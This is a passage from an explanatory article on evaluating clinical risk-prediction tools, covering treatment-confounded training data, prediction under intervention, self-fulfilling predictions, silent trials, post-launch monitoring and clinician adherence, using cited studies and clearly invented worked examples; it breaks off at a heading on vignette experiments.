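*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a classic case from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have deprived them of the care that lowered it.

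Here is how that can happen, with invented numbers for 10,000 patients.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Care in the records | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Deaths in the records | 50 | 990 |
| Risk the tool learns | 5% | 11% |
| Risk if treated at home | 25% | 12% |

1. The tool learns from the records that 5% of patients with asthma die.
2. A validation on other patients from the same hospital finds that 5% of those with asthma die, so the tool appears well calibrated.
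3. The hospital decides to treat everyone with a risk below 8% at home, which means all the patients with asthma.
4. Of those 1,000 patients, 250 die instead of 50.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can read. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see that weight and change it, whereas nobody could tell what else the neural networks had learned.

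Caruana and colleagues later built a model with readable parts from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It too linked asthma to a lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients in the latter two groups also got earlier or more aggressive care. Deleting a suspicious predictor does not fully solve the problem. If the invented tool ignored asthma, it would give everyone a risk of 10.4%, still far below the 25% that patients with asthma would face at home.

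The size of the distortion depends on how many patients got the treatment and how well it worked. If the treated and untreated patients in a group started with the same risk, then

recorded risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × proportion by which treatment cuts risk)

For the hypothetical patients with asthma, the "untreated" risk of 25% is their risk if treated at home. All of them received intensive care, which cut that risk by 80%, so their recorded risk is 25% × (1 − 0.8), or 5%.

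A milder version of this problem affects QRISK3, the ten-year cardiovascular risk score. British guidelines say that doctors should consider a statin for anyone whose risk is above 10%, as *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2021) explains. The developers of QRISK3 left out people who were already taking statins but ignored statins that people started later. Suppose 40% of people similar to a patient later started a statin, which cut their risk by a quarter. A score of 9.5% would then correspond to an untreated risk of about 10.6%, and the patient would miss the threshold because similar people had been treated.

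A doctor also cannot find out what a treatment would do by changing the inputs to an ordinary prediction model. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, try this with PREDICT, a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk. It gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication a risk of 15%. If the doctor changes the medication entry to "no", the risk drops to 11%. This does not mean she should stop taking the medication, because people on these drugs often have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not included in the model. *Making predictions under interventions* (2024) suggests that changing inputs in this way is widespread in health care.

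### Risk under current care, risk if untreated, and the difference treatment makes

An evaluator should decide which of three quantities the user needs.

| Quantity | Meaning | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | The chance of the event if doctors go on treating patients as they did in the records | Planning beds and staff, telling patients what to expect |
| Risk if untreated | The chance of the event if the patient does not get a particular treatment | Whether the patient needs that treatment |
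| Difference treatment makes | The risk if untreated minus the risk if treated | Choosing between treatments, sharing out a scarce one |

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend knowing a patient's risk both with and without treatment, because the difference alone omits information that can affect the patient's choice. A patient whose untreated risk is very low may not want treatment however well it works, and one who would probably die even with treatment may prefer to avoid it.

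Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show how far apart such figures can be, using 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis for kidney failure. The event is death within ten years and the treatment is a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimate:

- a 59% to 62% risk of dying if nobody received a transplant
- a 43% risk if transplants continue at the recent rate
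- a 34% risk of dying before getting a transplant.

The 43% would help a patient who wants to know what to expect, but it cannot show whether a transplant is worth having, because it mixes patients who got one with patients who did not. The model uses only age and type of dialysis, so the figures are illustrative.

For a sepsis alert, "untreated" should mean usual care without the alert, rather than no sepsis treatment, because hospitals are choosing whether to add the alert to usual care. Records from before the alert went live show patients' risk under that care. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) accept this approach for treatments that doctors use in a stable way, which can be left as part of usual care while the model deals separately with the treatment in question.

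The same sepsis score would be unsafe to use as a reason to reduce care. If the invented hospital stopped routine blood tests for patients with low scores, it would repeat the mistake from the pneumonia example, because the tests may be the reason some of those patients have low recorded risks.

### When an alert succeeds

When staff see a tool's output, their response can change the outcome it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two examples. A patient with a high predicted risk of readmission may get extra help and stay out of hospital, which makes the prediction look wrong. If staff withdraw life-saving treatment because a patient's predicted risk of death is high, the patient may die, and the prediction will look right.

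In the hypothetical hospital, 180 of the 1,344 flagged patients had sepsis, and staff had not yet recognised it in 72 of them. Suppose the alert goes live, staff respond to every flag, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those 72.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 1,344 | 1,344 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 180 | 144 |
| Missed patients with sepsis | 120 | 120 |
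| PPV | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 55% |

Early treatment prompted by the alert prevented sepsis in 36 people, who now all count as false alarms. If it had prevented all 180 cases, the PPV and sensitivity would both be zero.

*Explicit causal reasoning is needed* (Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) replies to an article by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh that described such models as victims of their own success. The usual remedy for falling accuracy is to retrain the model on recent records, but Sperrin and colleagues warn that updating a successful model makes the problem worse. Because staff have lowered the risk of the patients it flagged, the new version learns that such patients are at low risk and may stop flagging them.

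ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation of this problem, based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, retraining a mortality model once reduced its specificity by 9% to 39% with sensitivity held at 90%. A mortality model built after a kidney injury model had come into use lost 8% to 15% in specificity, so acting on one tool's predictions can make the data less reliable for building another.

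Accuracy can also fall for worse reasons. ACP Internist notes that the first wave of Covid-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts, and one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off. An evaluator cannot tell from a lower AUROC alone whether an alert is working or failing, so monitoring also has to cover treatments and patient outcomes.

### When a tool causes the outcome it predicted

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, study tools that harm patients without losing accuracy. In their example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. The hospital is therefore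 treating the wrong patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the results might be:

| | Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

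Twenty more patients have died, but the model now ranks patients better, so an evaluator who looked only at the AUROC would call the launch a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a tool self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after launch. They prove that some tools are both self-fulfilling and harmful, and work out how to interpret a change in AUROC in a simplified setting. In this setting, the tool uses one yes-or-no feature to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Before launch, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group on one side of a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Care therefore changes for only one of the two groups, and the AUROC rises if the groups' outcome rates move further apart and falls if they move closer together.

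| Care before launch | Who gets treatment after launch | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The table does not include AUROC on old records, so a tool that did well in external validation can still be harmful. In numerical experiments, some harmful tools gained more than 0.1 in AUROC, even without extreme treatment effects.

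Few hospital tools meet the assumptions. Staff were already treating some patients with sepsis before any alert, and a sepsis score uses many inputs, so the table can't be used to determine whether a sepsis alert is working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose the table as a way to check for harm after a tool has gone into use without proper testing. They also suggest that a low AUROC after launch, like the one found at Michigan in 2021, could in principle come from a tool that helped patients. Tests in which staff cannot see the scores, such as those at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, avoid this ambiguity.

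Calibration gives a clearer signal. The radiotherapy model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but after launch only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a tool calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after launch only if, in each group of patients, treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome. A tool that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not improved treatment decisions, at least for the predicted outcome.

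That last condition matters for sepsis because an alert might save lives by getting patients antibiotics sooner, yet prevent no sepsis and so stay calibrated. The proof also assumes exact calibration, but a hospital that prevents five of its 300 cases a year would not see the change in a calibration plot.

If the patient mix and the rest of care have stayed the same, the loss of calibration can measure the benefit of treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) formalises a method from radiotherapy research. Researchers build a model on patients from before a new treatment arrived, use it to predict how patients who got the treatment would have done without it, and compare the predictions with what happened. In the invented hospital, if the model predicted 180 cases among the flagged patients and only 144 occurred, the difference would suggest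 that the alert had prevented 36. A milder winter or a new infection-control policy could produce the same gap, which is one reason to prefer a randomised comparison.

Retraining can permanently hide a self-fulfilling prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. After the hospital retrains the model on data that include such deaths, it predicts an even lower chance of survival for similar patients.

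### Prediction under intervention

Instead of predicting what will happen to a patient under whatever care they get, developers can predict what would happen under a stated treatment plan. This is prediction under intervention. If the plan is "no transplant", the model estimates

Pr(T⁰ < τ | X)

where T⁰ is the time at which the event would happen without a transplant, τ is the prediction horizon and X stands for the patient's characteristics. Running the model again for the plan "transplant now" gives the risk with treatment, and subtracting one from the other gives the difference treatment makes.

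A model's predictions of outcomes without treatment can be checked against untreated patients, but those patients are usually healthier than the rest. Keogh and van Geloven (2023) use weights to correct for this in *Prediction under interventions*.

Suppose a model is tested on 200 patients and predicts that each has a 25% risk if untreated. Doctors mostly treated the patients who looked very ill. The hospital recorded how ill patients looked, but the model does not use that information.

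| How the patient looked | Patients | Left untreated | Events among the untreated | Weight | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not very ill | 100 | 80 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Very ill | 100 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 16 | | 50 |

The model correctly predicted that 25% of patients would have the event without treatment. It seems to overestimate risk when judged on the 100 untreated patients alone, of whom 16% had the event, because only one in five of the very ill patients went untreated. Counting each of those untreated very ill patients five times, and weighting the other untreated patients by the same rule, gives 50 events among 200 patients, or 25%.

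When patients can start treatment at any time, Keogh and van Geloven follow each untreated patient until treatment starts and then stop counting. They recalculate the weights as the patient's condition changes, and use them to work out calibration and the c-index, a version of the AUROC for events that happen at different times. The method depends on four assumptions:

- The records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome (exchangeability).
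- A patient's recorded outcome under a treatment is the one they would have had if someone had assigned them that treatment (consistency).
- Every kind of patient had some chance of following the plan (positivity).
- The model that produces the weights is correct.

In simulations where the method's assumptions held, it recovered the true performance, while the comparison with untreated patients alone gave misleading calibration and too high a c-index. When Keogh and van Geloven simulated violations of the assumptions, the method's estimates became biased, but in one set of simulations they were still closer to the truth in 58 of 64 comparisons.

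They also tried the method on 43,190 Americans waiting for a liver transplant. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The c-index was 0.749 for the predictions without a transplant, but only 0.561 for those with one. The model could identify patients who would do badly without a new liver, but was little better than chance at identifying those who would do badly with one. A hospital allocating livers would want to know how well the model performs in each case, which an ordinary validation would not have shown separately.

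Such a reanalysis would not work for the pneumonia patients if every patient with asthma went to intensive care. Positivity would fail because no patients with asthma would have been treated at home, so there would be none to weight more heavily.

Other methods rely on assumptions about how well the treatment works. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) separates checking whether the assumed treatment effect is right from checking whether the predicted risks are right if it is. To check the effect, it suggests repeating the validation with effects 10% or 20% larger and smaller. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (2026) tests a prostate cancer model on a simulated group of untreated men. It warns that this is not external validation, because the simulation came from the same data as the model.

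Data from a randomised trial of the treatment make these predictions easier to evaluate. Because treatment is assigned at random, the evaluator can compare predicted outcomes without treatment to those in the control group, and predicted outcomes under treatment to those in the treatment group. But van Geloven and colleagues (2025) point out that trials often have strict entry rules and few patients, and that randomisation does not solve the problem of people who stop taking the treatment. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* (2025) combines a trial with routine records from patients who meet the same entry criteria, because people who join trials may differ from those a hospital usually treats.

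### Where accuracy on old records still means something

Despite these problems, measuring accuracy on old records can still be useful, because the distortion depends on how much treatment happens between the prediction and the outcome. Under the earlier formula, if doctors treated 5% of a group and cut those patients' risk by 30%, an untreated risk of 20% would appear in the records as 19.7%. If they treated 80% and halved those patients' risk, it would appear as 12%.

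This problem mostly does not affect diagnostic tools. An ovarian tumour is already benign or malignant when ADNEX estimates the risk of malignancy, and later surgery cannot change which it was. ADNEX's AUROC and calibration therefore measure how well it predicts malignancy, which is what the surgeon needs to know, but they do not show whether more extensive surgery helps.

Treatment can change the outcome even over a short prediction horizon. The Hypotension Prediction Index predicts hypotension only minutes ahead, but if an anaesthetist raises the patient's blood pressure in that time, a correct warning counts as a false alarm.

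A manager who uses risk scores to plan beds wants the risk under current care, so ordinary validation is the right test until care changes. Records from before the launch are also suitable for testing an alert that adds a step to usual care. Some high-scoring patients in those records avoided sepsis because staff treated them early without an alert. It is fair to count them as false alarms because the alert would have added little to their care.

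Evaluators can group past patients by score and count how many in each group got the relevant treatment between the score and the outcome. If hardly any did, the accuracy figures need little correction. But if nearly all the patients in a low-risk group were treated, the hospital has no evidence that it can safely stop treating them.

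## Running the tool on live data before and after it is switched on

A tool that has passed every test on old records can still fail on its first day in use, because those records hold complete, tidied data and the live tool gets only the data available when it runs. A silent test, which some researchers call a silent trial or shadow mode, checks for this by running the finished tool on live data from current patients without showing the output to anyone treating them. Staff treat patients as usual, so the outcomes still show what happens without the tool.

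*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by a build-up of urine, have an obstruction. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in its first silent test. The researchers found changes in the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data.

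### Running a silent test

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, lists what a silent test adds to an external validation. It shows whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether more data are missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool impractical. For the invented hospital's bedside alert, the procedure could be:

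1. Lock the model, the threshold, the silencing period and the code that prepares the inputs.
2. Connect the tool to the live feed it will use in practice, not to the research database.
3. At every run, store the inputs exactly as they arrived, the score, the time, and whether an alert would have fired. Keep all of this where ward staff cannot see it.
4. Log every run that failed, every missing input and every impossible value.
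5. Wait until the patients have gone home, identify the sepsis cases, and calculate the same measures as in the test on old records.
6. Extract the same patients from the research database, score them again, and compare the two sets of scores.

The evaluator can also deliberately test the tool on difficult cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends doing this before doctors see any output, for example with X-rays distorted by metal implants.

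The length of the test depends on what the hospital wants to learn. The invented hospital has about 25 sepsis cases and 112 flagged admissions a month. A broken data feed will show up within days, and a month gives a fair idea of the number of alerts. Accuracy takes longer to measure. After four months and 100 sepsis cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take 16 months. The silent test at Tufts Medicine needed only three months because its hospitals had 1,049 cases in that time.

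Before the test starts, the hospital should write down its criteria for going ahead. These invented figures show the form such criteria might take.

| Check | Go ahead if | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scores that the tool produced | At least 99% | Repair the feed and restart |
| Blood results missing from the inputs | At most 5 points above the rate in old records | Repair the feed and restart |
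| Time from crossing the threshold to an alert being ready | Under 5 minutes for 95% of alerts | Repair the system and restart |
| Flagged admissions per day | 5 or fewer (3.7 expected) | Raise the threshold or find more staff |
| PPV | The whole margin of error is above 10% | Extend the test, or stop if the whole margin is below 10% |
| Correct flags that came before staff recognised sepsis | At least 30% (40% expected) | Stop, unless a repair explains the shortfall |

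If the PPV after four months is 13.4%, its margin of error runs from about 10.2% to 16.6%, so the alert would only just pass. Vickers and colleagues would probably object to this rule because they reject significance tests for choosing between tools. But extending a silent test is easy, so it is reasonable to wait for more data.

After any repair, the hospital needs to test the tool on new patients, because the team fitted the repair to the earlier ones. The hydronephrosis researchers checked their repair on two separate groups of patients.

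*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a radiology team in England ran software that prioritises chest X-rays in shadow mode before introducing it. Radiologists saw none of the output, so the hospital trust could approve the work as a service evaluation. The team then used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

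There is no agreed standard for silent tests. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a global review that found no formal guidelines and huge variation in method. Some tests used measures with no clinical value, and others were reported without details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Some of the review's researchers run CANAIRI, a project that is writing guidance. The project's paper, *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), identifies the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap.

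Few studies examine the people who will use these tools, even outside silent tests. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed six clinical evaluations, only one of which described the users. A minority of the 29 studies in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* included a prospective evaluation or a workflow test.

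### Why live results differ from results on old records

Part of the difference comes from changes over time in patients' illnesses and care, and the rest comes from the data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) separated the two at the University of Michigan. The model it studied predicts each day which adult inpatients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals.

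The team had built the model from a research database, which receives data between a day and a week after staff enter them. That is too late for daily predictions, so the team built a second, faster feed with a delay of less than eight hours, the length of a nursing shift. The two sources could disagree about the same patient on the same day for several reasons:

- Staff may enter vital signs late and backdate them. The research database then lists a reading at a time when the live tool did not have it.
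- Staff fill in or correct details such as weight and home address during the stay, and the database holds the later version.
- The code that marks someone as an inpatient can change during or after the stay. The live tool therefore had to find its patients from the hospital's census of occupied beds.

The model ran silently for almost a year from July 2020. The researchers then extracted the same patients' data from the research database and scored them again. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better.

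| Patients admitted | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two only in the data source. The AUROC was 0.005 higher in the second year, even though that year fell entirely within the Covid-19 pandemic, and 0.016 lower on the live feed. The data feed therefore accounted for all of the overall loss of 0.011. Only 188 patients developed the infection during the silent test, too few to rule out chance.

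The Brier score followed the reverse pattern, worsening by 0.023 from one year to the next but by only about 0.003 on the live feed. The researchers call the model's calibration fair, which seems generous. Fewer than 1% of patients had the infection, so a model that gave everyone the average risk would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's predicted risks must typically have been far above the real risk, so a hospital could use them only to rank patients.

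The small fall in AUROC also came with a larger change in staff workload. At a threshold fixed in advance, the PPV fell from 3.6% in the first year to 2.6% in the silent test, so staff would have needed to check about 38 flagged patients to find one infection, instead of 28.

To find the faults in the feed, the researchers compared all 8,070 live inputs with the database's versions. About three-quarters differed for at least one patient on one day, but only a fifth differed more than 1% of the time. Using data from the first half of the test, they then replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the database's version and recalculated the AUROC. Replacing the medication history raised it from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other group changed it by more than 0.005.

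Even medication history, which should not change, was affected, because the live tool had to combine the previous 90 days from the slow database and the fast feed, and the join between them was faulty. Engineers can repair a join like that without changing the model, but they can't repair the way staff enter data over the course of a stay. To deal with that, a developer could drop the inputs that staff tend to fill in late, or train the next version on saved copies of the live feed.

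The system also failed to run on 10 of the 356 days. In 46 hospital stays, the live and database scores differed by more than half of the scale, and 41 of these stays included many days when the system had failed. A test on old records would not have included such days.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Tools that read images can also run into problems on live data, even though a photograph does not change after someone takes it. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, had matched specialists on stored photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses put through it as too poor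 to grade. Some clinics had no room they could darken for the photographs. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture.

The nurses also had to upload each image over the internet. On a slow connection each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, and queues formed. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened only 100 patients that day instead of 200. These delays would not affect an AUROC calculated from stored images of good quality.

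The system did well when it could grade the images. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91% of patients with sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 85% for retina specialists who reviewed the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both. The system's accuracy on stored images therefore held up in live use, but how many patients benefited depended on lighting, cameras and internet connections.

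### Live results that matched the old records

Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, report much less trouble with live data. Most of them worked for the software company Dedalus Healthcare. They trained models for delirium (sudden confusion), sepsis and acute kidney injury separately at three German hospitals, then ran them in the hospitals' live record systems in 2021. The average AUROC at the end of the admission day was 0.83 on both old and live data. At discharge it was 0.948 on old data and 0.942 on live data.

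Some results differed from the averages. On admission day at one hospital, the delirium model's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.81. The figures at discharge are also weak evidence of how well the models give early warning, because by then the models had data from the whole stay.

These results do not really conflict with Michigan's, where the loss was also about 0.01. In both studies, the model came from the hospital where it ran. When Sun and colleagues applied each hospital's models to another hospital's live data, the average AUROC at discharge dropped from 0.94 to 0.86, and one kidney injury model's AUROC fell by 0.205. They could do this without installing anything because each system had saved the inputs for every prediction, so another model could score them later. A hospital that stores its inputs during a silent test can try out a rival tool or a new version in the same way.

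A delirium model from New York seems to have transferred better between hospitals. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Mount Sinai Hospital, where it scores patients aged 60 and over every day and trained assessors use the scores to decide whom to examine for delirium. Its live AUROC was 0.94. A later study in *JAMA Network Open* tested the model, without retraining it, at a sister hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports an AUROC of 0.91 there. The PPV was higher at Morningside (25.9% against 19.4%), perhaps because more of its patients had delirium.

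The accuracy figures from Mount Sinai seem to count every patient whom nobody examined as free of delirium. The sensitivity of 83%, specificity of 90% and PPV of 19.4% imply that about 3% of all patients had delirium, yet assessors found it in 17% of the roughly 3,000 patients they examined in the same period. Assessors mostly examined patients with high scores, so a patient with a low score who became confused could easily have counted as a correct prediction. This would inflate the AUROC and the sensitivity, and the same could be true at Morningside.

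### Monitoring after launch

Staff could see the output of the tools behind the German and New York figures, as they can whenever a tool is monitored after launch. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for research on such monitoring and found only 18 relevant studies, some of which did not involve a live tool. Most of the direct evidence came from wealthy countries, and much of it concerned radiology.

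The invented hospital could track the following:

| What to track | How often | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and missing inputs | Daily | Any failed run, or a sudden rise in missing values |
| Flagged admissions | Daily | No flags for two days |
| Alerts that staff opened, and how quickly | Monthly | A steady fall in the share opened |
| PPV, calibration and missed cases, overall and by patient group | Every three months | A change larger than chance would explain |
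| Time to antibiotics, and deaths from sepsis | Every three months | No improvement on the period before launch |
| Comments from staff | Continuously | The same complaint from several people |

With 3.7 flags a day on average, the hospital would have a day with no flags about nine times a year by chance, but two in a row only about once in four years. PPV is much noisier. In a month with 112 flags, it could fall from 13.4% to 8% by chance, so reviewing PPV monthly would raise many false alarms about the tool itself.

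El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting problems. Each row of the table therefore needs a named person who checks the figure and has the authority to switch the alert off.

Staff comments can reveal information missing from the record. At one of the German hospitals, users could comment on a kidney injury alert when they closed it. Of 134 responses, 34% called the alert useful, 28% called it a false alarm, and 38% came from users who already knew about the risk. Staff can also be wrong. Of 20 patients whose alerts users had called false alarms and who had since gone home, four had a diagnosis of kidney injury in their final records.

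The silent comparison ends once staff see the alerts, because their responses change the outcomes. An alert that helps prevent the predicted outcome lowers the tool's measured accuracy. Alerts can also raise measured accuracy, because staff run more tests on flagged patients and so find more cases among them, as probably happened with delirium.

Some checks still work after the tool is switched on. The live alert cannot have affected the scores a patient received before their first alert, so the hospital can compare those scores and their inputs with the ones from the silent test. It can also run a new version silently alongside the old one to find faults in the new version's data feed, but the new version's accuracy figures will still reflect care that the old version has influenced.

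A hospital can restore a fair comparison by withholding a random share of alerts. In the earlier example, the invented hospital's live alert prevents 36 of the 180 sepsis cases among flagged patients. Suppose the hospital now hides the alert for a random tenth of flagged admissions.

| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged admissions | 134 | 1,210 |
| Sepsis cases | 18 | 130 |
| PPV | 13.4% | 10.7% |

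The first column gives the PPV the tool would have if staff did not respond to it. Counting each of those 18 cases ten times gives 180, and adding the 120 cases the tool never flagged gives the original 300, so the sensitivity is again 60%. Keogh and van Geloven's weights for untreated patients use the same principle but rely on the records containing everything that influenced the doctors. Here the hospital withholds the alert at random, so it knows the weights exactly. The 2.7 percentage point gap between the columns estimates how much sepsis the alert prevents.

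A year's data could not show that the alert has any effect, because with only 18 cases in the first column, the margin of error on that gap is about 6 points either way. Hiding half of the alerts would cut the margin to about 3.5 points, which is still too wide. If ten hospitals of this size each hid half of their alerts for a year, the margin would fall to about 1.1 points.

The hospital should randomise by stay, so that all of a patient's alerts during that stay are either hidden or shown. Hiding alerts is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether they help, because patients then get the care they would have had before launch. But if nurses have come to rely on the alert and check patients less often when there is none, patients whose alerts are hidden could get worse care than before. Staff therefore need to know that no alert does not mean low risk.

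## How clinicians respond to the tool's output

An alert changes a patient's care only if someone notices it, decides to act on it, and manages to carry out the decision.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, describe this chain formally. (They are a different team from Yang, Jiao and colleagues, who wrote about clinical recognition.) They define three rates:

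- Use is the share of patients for whom the tool's recommendation enters the clinician's decision. A score that sits unread in the record does not count.
- Adherence is the share of those patients for whom the clinician's intended decision matches the recommendation.
- Execution is the share of patients whose actual treatment matches what the clinician intended. A doctor may prescribe a drug that the patient then refuses.

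In the invented hospital, 72 of the flagged patients have sepsis that staff have not yet recognised. Suppose staff read 80% of alerts, decide to act on 60% of those they read, and carry out 90% of those decisions. Then about 31 patients (72 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9) get earlier care. More than half of the 72 do not, although none of the three rates is very low.

Adherence can be misleading because it also counts cases where the tool raises no flag and staff take no action. If the hospital's staff looked at the tool's output for all 10,000 admissions, ignored all 1,344 flags and took no action for the other 8,656 patients, their adherence would be 87%. A hospital should therefore report adherence separately for flagged patients.

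### Five strategies to compare

"Using the tool" can mean several things, so Yang and colleagues ask evaluators to specify which one they are comparing with care without the model. They combine each of two assumptions about decisions with each of two about execution, giving four model-guided strategies.

| | Clinicians follow every recommendation | Clinicians may modify recommendations |
|---|---|---|
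| Every decision is carried out | Strict model-guided care | Clinician-modified care |
| Some decisions are not carried out | Strict guidance with execution constraints | Clinician modification with execution constraints |

A decision curve shows a tool's net benefit if clinicians always follow its recommendations. When a hospital turns on an alert, the benefit will depend on how clinicians actually respond. Always following the tool is not necessarily best, since clinicians may override a recommendation for good reasons.

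The fifth strategy, no-model care, differs from usual care when usual care already includes a model. The four health systems that tested the second Epic Sepsis Model were already using alerts from the first, so a comparison with their usual care would show the value of the upgrade.

The framework covers a single yes-or-no treatment, but doctors' responses are often more complicated. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* studied how 24 intensive care clinicians responded to AI recommendations for treating sepsis in real cases. HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* lists the four behaviours observed: ignore, rely, consider and negotiate. A doctor who negotiates follows only part of the advice, for example by giving the recommended fluids but withholding the recommended drug.

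### Why agreement does not prove influence

Treatment that matches a tool's recommendation may not have been influenced by it. Suppose all 180 patients with sepsis whom the hypothetical tool flagged get antibiotics. Staff had already recognised sepsis in 108 of them and would have treated them anyway. A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. If a flagged patient gets no antibiotics, the doctor may have rejected the advice, never seen it, or accepted it and been unable to get the drug to the patient.

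Hospital records can show how clinicians respond to a tool only if they date from after its launch and log who considered the recommendation, not just that an alert appeared on a screen. Yang and colleagues suggest recording whether the clinician reviewed the recommendation before deciding, what they intended to do, what the patient received, and why any of these differed.

Even perfect logs can be misleading if the hospital reduces them to one average. Yang and colleagues imagine a tool that recommends treatment for everyone in two groups of equal size. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in the first group and has no effect in the second. The table below shows their example for 1,000 patients, with a last column for a treatment that harms the second group as much as it helps the first.

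| Share who follow the advice | Overall adherence | Bad outcomes prevented | If treatment harms the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for patients who benefit, 50% for the others | 70% | 90 | 40 prevented |
| 50% for patients who benefit, 90% for the others | 70% | 50 | 40 caused |

A tool with 70% adherence can therefore be either useful or harmful. This matters for the sepsis alert because the patients it could help most don't look ill, and nurses may well be more likely to dismiss alerts about them. If staff acted on only 40% of the alerts they read about the 72 unrecognised patients, about 21 of those patients would get earlier care instead of 31, even if adherence across all flags stayed at 60%.

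### Vignette experiments

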